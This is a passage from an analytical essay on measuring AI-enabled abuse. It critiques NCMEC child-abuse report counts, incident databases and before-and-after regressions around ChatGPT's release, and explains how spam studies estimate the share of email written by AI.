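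### What remains of the rise

NCMEC has since replaced the 1.5 million with "more than 400,000". The current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides these reports as follows.

| What the 2025 reports concern | Reports (more than) |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
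| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unknown | 200,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material, which matches the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. That description may be too broad, because "engaging with" a file through AI could include uploading an old photograph to a chatbot that refused to process it. In half of all the reports, AI's role is unknown.

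NCMEC has not published figures for 2023 and 2024 in the same categories, which a like-for-like comparison would need. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked it for yearly figures of this kind in June 2026. Until they appear, only a rough calculation is possible. Excluding Amazon, the total rose 11-fold, from about 36,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025. Counting only the 182,000 for 2025 gives a fivefold rise, which is probably too low because it compares a narrow category in 2025 with a broad one in 2024.

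Following a single company removes the effect of new companies starting to report. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up 79-fold from 947 a year earlier, according to a WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. The content count also depends on how many people use OpenAI's products, what those products can do and how well the company searches, so it does not measure offending alone.

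NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The companies' labels therefore missed most of the AI-made imagery, and also covered a million files that had nothing to do with it. IWF (2026) reports that a separate count by analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, was still rising in 2026.

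AI-made abuse imagery has therefore very probably increased a great deal, but CyberTipline data cannot show by how much. The total number of reports also shows no jump. NCMEC received more than 20 million reports of all kinds in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Amazon's retractions reduce the 2025 figure to about 20.2 million, of which about 2% were linked to AI.

EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) repeats a calculation by Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, that AI-linked reports rose by more than 8,400% from 2023 to 2025. The arithmetic is right, but in 2023, the baseline year, companies could mark a file as AI-generated only during the last few months. The article includes Childlight's own warning that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

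The figures for 2026 will contain new reporting artefacts. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman opened an inquiry into eight companies' reporting, and by August all eight had changed their practices. *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) lists the changes. Amazon now has people check matches before it reports them, TikTok and Discord send fewer irrelevant reports, and xAI, the maker of Grok, includes the prompts behind generated images. The first two changes would lower the total. The third could move reports from the "unknown" category into the specific ones, which would look like a rise in AI-generated imagery.

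### Incident databases

Researchers who want a count across all kinds of abuse often use databases of AI incidents. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories, and editors decide which to accept. The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them.

In both, the chance of detection is largely the chance that a journalist writes about the case. An ordinary phishing email has almost no chance of being covered, whether or not a language model wrote it, while the first cloned voice of a minister is reported worldwide. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the count rises. Once cloned voices are no longer news, the count may fall even as the fraud spreads.

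Some entries in the OECD's incident monitor record research findings or speeches rather than events. *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* covers a research finding about the share of spam that AI writes. The finding concerns an enormous number of emails but adds only one to the count, as a single fraud would. *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cybercrime Effectiveness and Volume* covers a conference speech in which the head of a cybersecurity nonprofit warned about AI-enabled scams. The monitor's automatic explanation is that the article describes harm already taking place. By that rule, every new warning about a surge in AI crime raises the count and so adds to the apparent evidence of a surge.

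These collections are useful for finding cases and showing that a type of abuse existed by a certain date. Their yearly totals are not suitable for a break test. Dividing the totals by the number of articles about AI would remove part of the effect of media attention, but not the preference for what is new.

### Real steps that a count can miss

Suppose phishing gangs go from sending one million emails a month to two million, while email providers raise the share they block from 98% to 99%. Each month 20,000 emails still get through, so complaints stay flat even though attacks have doubled. Counts of blocked mail would show the increase, but security vendors' phishing figures also grow whenever the vendors gain customers.

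As AI tools improve, AI fraud can grow without a rise in reports, because victims notice the AI less often. If victims notice the AI in 20% of 1,000 frauds, they report 200 AI frauds. If a year later there are 2,000 such frauds but victims notice the AI in only 10%, they again report 200. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI has this weakness. Trained analysts can also find AI harder to detect as it improves. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) used to recognise many AI images by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that this no longer worked in 2025.

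Counts of finished work, such as arrests or completed investigations, also stop rising when staff reach capacity. If a police unit can handle 500 cases a month and arrivals double from 450 to 900, its completed cases rise by only 11%. If 300 of the 900 are false alarms that take just as long to check, the unit completes about 333 genuine cases, fewer than before, although genuine arrivals have risen by a third. The backlog would show the increase better than completed cases.

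The Washington Times (2026) describes companies reporting so many innocuous images that investigators were distracted from valid cases. Police said more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on were unusable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

### Repairs and their limits

An easy first check is to break a jump down by who reported it. Amazon filed 73% of the original 1.5 million, and when a jump comes mostly from one organisation, analysts should ask that organisation about it before running any statistical test. A fixed panel counts only reports from organisations that reported throughout the period. This prevents newcomers from creating a step, but it can leave out the places where new abuse appears. A panel fixed in 2022 would exclude xAI, which was founded in 2023 and filed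 more than 135,000 reports in 2025. A company can also stay in the panel but change what it puts in a report, as OpenAI's figures show.

Definitions need to stay constant too. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two. These would be far clearer than a single category, but switching to them would break the series, so the recording body should apply the old and new rules side by side for a while. If it counts 1,000 cases under the old rules and 1,300 under the new ones, analysts can multiply earlier figures by 1.3, as long as the mix of cases has not changed much. Better categories also need companies to fill them in. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was redesigning its system over several years to allow more detailed reports, but that the result would depend on what companies chose to provide.

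When the amount of searching varies, researchers can divide the number of finds by it. If a hotline increases its analysts' hours from 1,000 to 3,000 and its finds rise from 500 to 1,200, the count rises 140% but finds per hour fall from 0.5 to 0.4. That fall does not prove there is less abuse, because the analysts may have searched the worst sites first. Few organisations publish how much they search, and Amazon's "billions" of items is too vague to calculate a rate from.

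Victim surveys avoid the reporting system by asking a random sample of people what happened to them. Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Light Index*, combined such surveys for Childlight and estimated that 6.7% of children had experienced online solicitation in the past year. But the surveys define solicitation differently, and some ask about the past year while others ask about all of childhood. Willingness to disclose may also vary between regions, and South Asia, the Middle East and much of Africa have few representative surveys. Even a perfectly consistent survey needs a large sample to detect a change. With 2,000 children in each of two years and a true rate near 6.7%, the rate would have to rise by about 23%, to roughly 8.2%, before the difference became statistically significant. Surveys are also little help in measuring the AI share, since victims often cannot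 tell whether AI was used.

The remaining option is to reclassify the old records, which researchers call back-coding. Coders apply today's definitions to a random sample from each year, ideally without knowing the dates. Files from before 2022 also help test the coders' accuracy, since nearly every "AI-generated" label on a photograph from 2015 must be a mistake. Back-coding can identify cases that nobody labelled at the time, as NCMEC's staff did with newly submitted files, but only if the records contain enough detail. Amazon's original reports contained neither the image nor its hash, so NCMEC could not have reclassified them itself.

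## Before-and-after tests around the release of ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel made the most direct attempt to detect a step change in online abuse at ChatGPT's release. They fitted the segmented regression to the weekly number of reports on two websites that collect complaints about abuse, with 30 November 2022 as the event date. They later retitled the paper *Unintentional Consequences* and now describe its result as an early warning.

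They expected a rise because a chatbot lets people with little skill write convincing scam messages and working code, and saves time for offenders who already have those skills. They also draw on the idea that technology tends to magnify people's existing intentions, including criminal ones.

The first website, AbuseIPDB, collects reports of attacks and other unwelcome traffic from particular IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Server administrators can set their security software to file reports automatically. AbuseIPDB publishes only the last 30 days, so Luu and Samuel recovered older figures from an internet archive. Their data cover 464,190,074 reports from 1 January 2022 to 29 October 2023. The second website, Chainabuse, lets members of the public report cryptocurrency scams. Luu and Samuel took 281,115 reports from it, dated 1 January 2021 to 10 October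 2023.

### How large the jumps were

Before ChatGPT's release, the weekly count on AbuseIPDB was growing by 14,110 a week. It then jumped by 1.12 million, with a 95% interval from 625,000 to 1.61 million. The weekly gain fell by 16,670, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). On Chainabuse, the weekly count had been growing by 4.2 a week. It jumped by 722, with an interval from 416 to 1,028, and the weekly gain rose by 10.2 (p = 0.044).

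Extending each pre-release trend line to the release gives a baseline for the jump. The AbuseIPDB line rises from 3.93 million reports a week to 4.61 million at the release, 48 weeks later. The Chainabuse line rises from 529 to 950 over 100 weeks.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weekly reports at the release | 4.61 million | 950 |
| Jump | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Jump in weeks of earlier growth | 79 | 171 |
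| Gap above the old trend at the end of the data | about 340,000 (6%) | about 1,180 (103%) |

Measuring the jumps in weeks of earlier growth is unreliable because the rate of that growth is uncertain. The interval for the earlier AbuseIPDB trend runs from slightly below zero to 28,700 a week. At the upper end, the jump equals only 39 weeks of growth.

The two series diverged after the release. Luu and Samuel call the weekly decline on AbuseIPDB trivial next to the jump, but over 47 weeks it cancelled 70% of the jump, and at that rate it would have cancelled the rest by mid-March 2024. They suggest that the decline came from greater awareness of AI scams and better defences. Since the decline is not statistically significant, the data fit a lasting level shift about as well as a spike that fades.

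### The checks for autocorrelation and Bitcoin's price

In an appendix, Luu and Samuel repeat both regressions with an ARIMA model to allow for autocorrelation, which is about 0.6 in both series. Because of this autocorrelation, the 48 weeks of AbuseIPDB data before the release provide only about as much information as 12 independent weeks would.

The AbuseIPDB jump passes this check, with a wider interval of 518,000 to 1.72 million. However, all four coefficients match those of the ordinary regression in every printed digit. That would be unlikely if the software had estimated them again, so it may have stopped at its starting values.

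For Chainabuse, the paper also controls for the price of Bitcoin, because a rising price attracts both investors and thieves. The estimated jump barely changes, at 700 a week, but its interval now runs from 58 to 1,342, or about 6% to 140% of the expected level. The change in slope is no longer significant (p = 0.263), so this check does not support the "sustained growth" in crypto scams that the abstract still reports.

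The Chainabuse test also has very little power. Its standard error is 328 reports a week, so the true jump would have to be about 920 reports a week, nearly doubling the total, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Significant estimates from tests with such low power tend to be too large, so the real jump may well have been smaller than the estimated 76%.

Another check is whether each series returns to its trend after a disturbance. If every disturbance shifts it permanently, the series has a unit root. It then wanders, and a regression will find impressive jumps at many arbitrary dates. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test rules out a unit root when its statistic is strongly negative. Luu and Samuel report −4.968 for AbuseIPDB, about what an autocorrelation of 0.6 would produce. For Chainabuse they report +14.531 with a p-value below 0.001, but these figures can't both be right,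 because a large positive statistic is no evidence against a unit root. A missing minus sign would not quite explain the result, since a weekly series of this length with an autocorrelation of 0.65 should give roughly −5 or −6. They may have run the test on daily data.

### Changes in the websites themselves

Chainabuse opened on 18 May 2022 with hundreds of reports, according to *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022), a press release from TRM Labs, which runs the site. The study's series begins in January 2021, at a fitted level of 529 reports a week, so about 72 of its 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release predate the site. Reports dated to those weeks must have entered the database later. They may have come from another site, or users may have given the date of the scam instead of the date of the report.

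A new website's growth can create a false step change. In a hypothetical database, the count stays at 600 reports a week for 72 weeks, all imported from elsewhere. The site then opens to the public, and the weekly count rises by 30 each week, with no change in that trend when ChatGPT appears in week 100. The regression fits one straight line to the first 100 weeks, so it predicts about 1,020 reports a week at ChatGPT's release, when the actual count is 1,470. It therefore shows a false jump of about 450 reports a week, or 44%.

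Users may also have moved to Chainabuse from an older site, BitcoinAbuse. Figures in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) imply that BitcoinAbuse received about 67,000 reports in 2022, or 1,290 a week, but about 14,000 from January to early June 2023, or roughly 620 a week. BitcoinAbuse's weekly reports therefore fell by about 670 at around the time Chainabuse's rose by 722.

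Those two numbers may be similar by coincidence, since the first compares averages over long periods. But if people switched from BitcoinAbuse to Chainabuse, the Chainabuse count would rise even if the number of scams did not change. In early June 2023 BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its visitors to Chainabuse, which would have added to the later growth. On 11 October, the day after the study's series ends, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports in one database. If Luu and Samuel downloaded their data after the merger, their series may include some of BitcoinAbuse's reports.

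The number of reports BitcoinAbuse received each year also provides an informal placebo test. It nearly quadrupled from 2018 to 2019, rose by a third in 2020 and fell by almost half in 2021, all before ChatGPT was released, so a 76% change is not unusual for websites like these.

It is unclear which reports the Chainabuse regression includes. The fitted values of an ordinary regression add up to the same total as the data. For AbuseIPDB they add up to about 470 million, close to the number collected. For Chainabuse they add up to only about 163,000, so about 118,000 of the 281,115 reports seem to be missing from the weekly series. The paper's description of the data does not explain why. According to TRM Labs, Chainabuse had received nearly 500,000 reports by October 2023.

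AbuseIPDB's count depends on who reports to it. If a large hosting company links its security software to the site, it can add many thousands of automatic reports a week about attacks that were already happening. Luu and Samuel's regression has no variable for the number of reporters. A panel of servers that reported throughout both years would show whether each had seen more attacks.

### Other events at the same time

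FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) includes $8.7 billion from the FTX fraud in its crime total for 2022. The collapse probably led people to look harder at their investments and report losses they had ignored. It also gave new targets to scammers who specialise in promising to recover lost money. Among the crypto scams that Gomez and colleagues classified from another reporting service, recovery scams had the highest median loss, $1,700. Including Bitcoin's price in the regression removes only the part of FTX's effect that moved with that price.

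FTX is a much less plausible explanation for the jump at AbuseIPDB, which has little to do with cryptocurrency. The best evidence in Luu and Samuel's favour is that two unrelated websites both recorded a jump. But the AbuseIPDB data from before the release cover only January to November 2022, so they contain no earlier December. If attacks or reports usually rise at the end of the year, the regression would attribute that rise to ChatGPT.

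A control series could have helped with both problems. Luu and Samuel write that one would strengthen this kind of analysis, but they did not use one. They also advise caution about inferring cause and effect, since observational data rarely account for everything else that changed.

The timing of the jumps is hard to reconcile with what is known about adoption. Some immediate effect is possible, since a scammer could have pasted a chatbot's text into an email on the first day. But a 24% rise in hostile traffic within days is harder to explain, because much of that traffic comes from automated tools that somebody would have had to rewrite or replace. A study of 100 million posts on underground forums, co-led by the University of Strathclyde, found that cybercriminals had been struggling to adopt AI.

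Fortune (2023) reported that the security company Darktrace also saw little change in the total number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users, although the attackers' tactics had shifted. Darktrace's customers are not a random sample of the internet, but a 25% increase in attacks across the internet should probably have been visible among them.

Reports to Chainabuse and AbuseIPDB probably rose around the end of 2022. On Chainabuse, the site's own growth and the collapse of FTX could explain the rise at least as well as ChatGPT. The jump on AbuseIPDB is statistically stronger and has no obvious single cause, but it is weak evidence for an effect of AI because there is less than a year of earlier data.

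### What other studies of the same date found

Luu and Samuel describe their study as the first to test warnings about AI-enabled crime with data of this kind. Most other regressions around ChatGPT's release concern ordinary online behaviour, but some of them show how often tests using this date produce false findings.

*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used the same type of regression on 175 features of headlines, such as word choice and grammar, for each of two release dates, making 350 regressions in total. At the 5% level, about 17 of them would show a significant change by chance even if AI had no effect. The researchers also found significant changes at the release dates of GPT-1 and Gopher, early language models that hardly any journalist could have used. These dates served as placebos, and the results suggest that headlines were changing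 anyway.

Difference-in-differences, a common improvement, subtracts the change in a less exposed group from the change in an exposed group over the same period. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with four similar platforms that ChatGPT should have affected less. It also estimated a separate effect for each of the 25 weeks after the release, which helps distinguish a gradual effect from a sudden one. The comparison removes the effects of shocks common to all five platforms, but not those of events that affected only Stack Overflow.

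Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, went further. They asked whether people stopped seeking advice on the discussion site Reddit once a chatbot could answer them. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, where members mostly share projects and photographs. Their regression has this form:

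log(1 + posts) = community level + month effect + d × (exposed community after the release) + error

The community level accounts for lasting differences in size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all of Reddit at once. The coefficient d is the difference-in-differences estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later, because advice communities have their own seasonal patterns. They found that posts in the advice communities increased by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies had reported falls of 8% to 25% in similar activity on Reddit and Stack Overflow.

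To find out why the results differed so much, they ran the same analysis at 66 placebo dates before ChatGPT existed. The analysis found effects at many of those dates, some as large as the published ones, because different types of community had been diverging for years. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the 66 tests are not independent, but they show how much change the method finds without ChatGPT.

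In one of their results, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, with a p-value of 0.002. Posts in these communities had already been falling by about 18% a year relative to the same hobby communities, so the existing trend explained the fall. The low p-value showed that the fall was unlikely to be random noise, but it didn't show that the fall began with ChatGPT's release or that chatbots had replaced human answers.

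### A stronger test for abuse

The same approach would work for online abuse with five or more years of monthly reports. An analyst could repeat the test at dozens of placebo dates and see whether the jump in December 2022 was unusual. AbuseIPDB's 48 weeks of data allow almost no placebo dates. Even with more history, the main comparison need not cover more years. Ibrahim and Zaki used their long history for the placebo dates but compared periods only a year apart, because the communities diverged more over longer gaps.

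Within a single website, one type of report may be a useful control for another. Gomez and colleagues' classifier uses victims' descriptions to sort crypto reports by type. Romance scams depend on long written conversations, so a language model should help with them a great deal. Another type involves no conversation, because malware detects when the victim copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the thief's. Suppose weekly reports of romance scams rise from 200 to 300 while reports of this malware rise from 100 to 130. If the website's growing popularity raised both by 30%, reports of romance scams rose by a further 15% or so (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15).

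One weakness of this comparison is that chatbots can also help to write malware, which would make the estimated effect too small. Another is that FTX's collapse may have affected some types of report more than others. The classifier also makes mistakes, with 92% precision and 87% recall (the share of relevant reports it found) in tests on unfamiliar reports. But if the same classifier were applied to every year, changes in how victims label their reports would not create a step.

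Controls can also come from other countries. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and Italy's data protection authority had it blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the Italian ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In the first two business days, affected users became less likely to release software, although their total activity did not change systematically. A ban like this is a sharper test than a launch, because any effect should appear when access stops and disappear when it returns. For fraud, however, the test depends on where the offenders are. An Italian victim may be talking to a scammer in Cambodia, where the ban had no effect, and offenders in Italy could get around it with software that hides their location.

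The analyst should also look at more than one measure of abuse. Reports of cybercrime rose during the pandemic, but *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data* cites a survey of Americans that found no major change in the number of victims. A real increase in crypto scams after ChatGPT's release should appear in victim surveys and in payments to scammers as well as in reports. Gomez and colleagues used reported addresses to trace $510 million of criminal revenue that earlier work had missed. Payment data depend partly on reporting, because analysts can trace only the addresses they know about, but the blockchain records the date of each payment, however late the victim reports it.

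Finally, the analyst should state in advance how quickly offenders are likely to adopt the tool. For example, the regression variable that switches from 0 to 1 at the release could instead rise evenly over 26 weeks. If the full effect were 24%, reports would then be only about 4% above trend after four weeks. An immediate jump of 24% would suggest a cause other than gradual adoption of the tool.

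Comparing later years allows for slow adoption but makes other causes harder to exclude. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, when far more people were using chatbots. By then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to show AI-written answers above its search results, and either could have changed how many people posted. An abuse study that waits two years for offenders to adopt AI will likewise have difficulty separating AI's effect from the effects of new reporting rules, bank safeguards and changes in the price of Bitcoin.

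## Estimating how much spam is written by AI

Luu and Samuel had to assume when offenders began using AI. For spam, researchers can estimate this directly, because security companies keep old emails and can compare text from before and after ChatGPT's release. The comparison gives an estimate of the share of spam written by AI. This share shows when and how fast spammers adopted AI, but not whether spam became more common.

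A detector can give a good estimate of the share of emails in a large collection that AI wrote if researchers know how often the detector makes mistakes. It can't tell with certainty whether AI wrote a particular email.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector will flag some emails that people wrote and miss some that AI wrote. The false positive rate is the fraction of human-written emails that it flags. Researchers can measure this on emails from before ChatGPT's release, because people wrote nearly all of them. The detection rate is the fraction of AI-written emails that it flags. Researchers measure this by having language models write emails and running the detector on them.

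The emails that a detector flags are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 52% of this month's spam as AI-written. The true AI-written share is then (0.52 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 57%. In a batch of 1,000 spam emails, AI wrote about 573, and the detector catches 516 of them. It also wrongly flags 4 of the other 427, for a total of 520 flagged emails, or 52%.

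When AI use is rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the detector flags 3% of emails, the formula gives a true share of 2.2%, but only 0.6% if the false positive rate is really 2.5%. This makes it hard to tell when spammers started using AI. Once AI use is common, the detection rate matters more. If the detector flags 52% of emails, lowering the assumed detection rate from 90% to 70% raises the estimate from 57% to 74%.

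Researchers who are unsure of the detection rate can assume that the detector catches every AI-written email. In the example, this gives a minimum of 51.5%, because any AI-written emails the detector missed would raise the true share.

### Barracuda's spam from 2022 to 2025

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025), presented at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference, was the first large study of this kind. The researchers came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, an email security company. They analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025, including about ten months of emails from before ChatGPT's release.

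Hao and colleagues ran three detectors on the emails, calibrating each on the pre-ChatGPT emails and a varied set of emails they had generated with language models. All three showed AI use rising after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. For their main estimates, they used the most precise detector, the one whose flags were most often right. They estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise attempts. If that detector missed one AI-written email in ten, the true share for spam would be about 57%.

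*AI Now Generates Majority of Spam and Malicious Emails* (Coker) reports that the share of spam written by AI rose steadily from November 2022 until early 2024 and jumped in March 2024. It then fluctuated before peaking at 51% in the last month of the data. The AI-written share of business email compromise spiked to just over a tenth in July 2023, according to *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* (Greenberg). It grew by only a few percentage points in the next 21 months.

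Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Coker that the cause of the March 2024 jump was unclear. Spammers may have started using newly released models, or the mix of spam types may have changed. A change in the mix can raise the AI share even if no sender changes methods. Suppose AI writes 40% of advertising spam and 10% of all other spam. If advertising grows from half of all spam to 80%, the overall AI share rises from 25% to 34%.

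Some independent evidence suggests that offenders were using AI more at the time. Netcraft, a company that tracks fraudulent websites, reports in *Scam Sites at Scale* that AI-written text on these sites grew between March and August 2024, with a notable spike among fake online shops. But Netcraft identified the text partly by visible signs of a language model in product descriptions, so offenders who carelessly left those signs in were the easiest to find.

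The jump could also be the steep middle of an S-curve. A share cannot go above 100%, so a straight line is a poor model for it. A better test would use the log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), because the most common S-curve becomes a straight line on that scale. A rise from 1% to 10% is then about as large as one from 10% to 51%. If the March 2024 value were still well above the line, that would be better evidence of a break.

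News reports have often misquoted the result. Both Coker and Greenberg apply the 51% to spam and malicious emails together, though the figure for business email compromise was only 14%. Barracuda (2026), in its summary of a Forbes article, gives 51% as the share of spam detected between February 2022 and April 2025 that AI wrote. That can't be right, because the share was close to zero for the first ten of those 39 months and never went above 51%. If the amount of spam were the same each month, the average share could be at most 38%.

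### What spammers used AI for

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* found that AI-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than human-written ones, but were about as urgent in tone. Hao concluded that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

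Some of the difference in style may come from the detectors. A detector trained to associate polished, formal writing with AI will flag polished emails, so the flagged emails will be more polished than the rest even if AI wrote only some of them. This objection applies less to the finding about urgency, since urgency is not an obvious mark of AI writing.

The researchers also found groups of spam emails that seemed to be reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of an advertisement to see which works best, but the emails don't show that anyone measured the results. Spammers may instead have wanted to avoid filters that look for repeated text. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that the two main uses of AI were evading filters and reducing errors.

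AI's share of spam also depends on whether analysts count every email sent or only distinct texts. If one campaign sends 1,000 copies of a human-written email and another sends 1,000 different AI-written variants, AI wrote half of the emails sent. If analysts remove duplicates first, the identical emails count as one, and AI's share rises to 99.9%.

### Why other companies' figures differ

Other security companies' estimates range from much lower to much higher than Barracuda's. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), which the company later updated, sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025. At most 10% were AI-written in any month. This does not contradict the figure of 51%, because Mimecast's sample mixed harmless emails with malicious ones. For an estimate of 10% from 2,000 emails, sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the choice of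 emails and detector matters much more.

At the other extreme, *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing with language models, cites a claim by the security training company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails involved AI. This figure is for phishing, not spam, and "involved" could mean anything from correcting a sentence to writing the whole email. Nobody can convert such a figure into a comparable share without a false positive rate and a detection rate.

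The security company VIPRE reported that AI wrote 40% of business email compromise emails in the second quarter of 2024, according to Digitalisation World's *40% of Business Email Compromise emails are AI-generated*. That is almost three times the estimate by Hao and colleagues for a year later. VIPRE was probably using a much broader definition, because it classed 49% of all the spam it detected as business email compromise.

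Short emails are hard for every detector to classify. BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell if a phishing email was written by* reports that, according to the security company Egress, 44.9% of phishing emails had fewer than 250 characters and another 26.5% had fewer than 500. Detectors at the time did not work or were unreliable on these emails, which made up 71.4% of the total. Excluding them restricts the estimate to longer emails, which AI may be more likely to write, but including them lowers the detection rate. A request for an urgent bank transfer can be two sentences long, so the 14% estimate for business email compromise is probably less reliable than the 51% estimate for spam.

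### Estimating the share without labelling any text

Researchers can also estimate the AI share from how often words occur in a whole collection. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of AI-written ones, and in 3% of the sentences in the collection. The AI share is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. This is the same correction as before, treating the word as a very weak detector with a 1% false positive rate and an 11% detection rate. The estimate from a single word is poor, but combining many words can make it precise.

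Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used this approach. Their method treats each collection as a mixture:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in AI text

The method estimates the two probabilities from the words in human-written and AI-written samples. α is the fraction of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed, and the method finds the value of α that makes the whole collection most likely.

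They applied it to about 687,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 304 million job postings, 537,000 press releases from companies and nearly 16,000 from the United Nations. They also tested it on mixtures of old human-written text and AI-written text in known proportions. For complaints, the estimates were 1.8% when the true share was 0%, 12.2% when it was 10% and 26.5% when it was 25%. Correcting for this error of about two percentage points would reduce their latest figure for complaints from 17.7% to about 16%. However, the method cannot reliably detect AI text that people have heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

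*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) introduced a method for estimating AI use that needs no AI-written samples. The researchers searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. If earlier trends predict that 20% of abstracts will contain at least one word from a group, and 32% do, the excess is 12 percentage points. AI must then have changed at least 12% of the abstracts, provided nothing else made those words more popular. The true share is probably higher, since a language model can change an abstract without adding any of the words.

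With this method, Kobak and colleagues estimated that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gave a minimum of 10%. The change in vocabulary was larger than the one the COVID-19 pandemic caused, so an ordinary shift in topics is unlikely to explain it.

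The excess vocabulary method would be harder to use on spam than on scientific abstracts, where word use changes slowly. A new type of scam can make words like "parcel" or "crypto" common within weeks. Analysts would have to count only style words, such as "delve", and check that their frequency had been stable before 2022.

### Did spammers adopt AI faster than other people?

The table compares spam with the ordinary writing that Liang and colleagues studied. The figures for ordinary writing are uncorrected, so they include a few percentage points of false positives.

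| Type of text | AI share in 2023 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Job postings by small firms | 6–10% (July) | level or slightly lower (October 2023) |
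| Business email compromise | just over 10% (July) | at least 14% (April 2025) |
| Spam | rising steadily | at least 51% (April 2025) |

Spammers probably came to use AI more than other writers did, but there is little sign that they started sooner. In most of the ordinary writing, AI use rose sharply three or four months after ChatGPT's release and levelled off in late 2023. The largest reported jump in spammers' use of AI came later, in March 2024. In mid-2023, people who attempted business email compromise seem to have used AI about as much as people who wrote to a financial regulator, or slightly less.

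The comparison is rough because one study counts emails, the other counts sentences, and they use different methods. The levelling off may also be partly a result of missed AI text. Liang and colleagues note that it could mean either that everybody who wanted AI already had it or that text from newer models had become harder to recognise. A fairer comparison would run the same detector on spam and on legitimate emails to the same companies.

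The delay of several months is also a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the 24% jump in attack reports that Luu and Samuel found at its release. If ordinary writers, who only had to paste text into a chatbot, took three or four months to show a clear change, attackers are even less likely to have changed their methods within days.

### How far the 51% can be generalised

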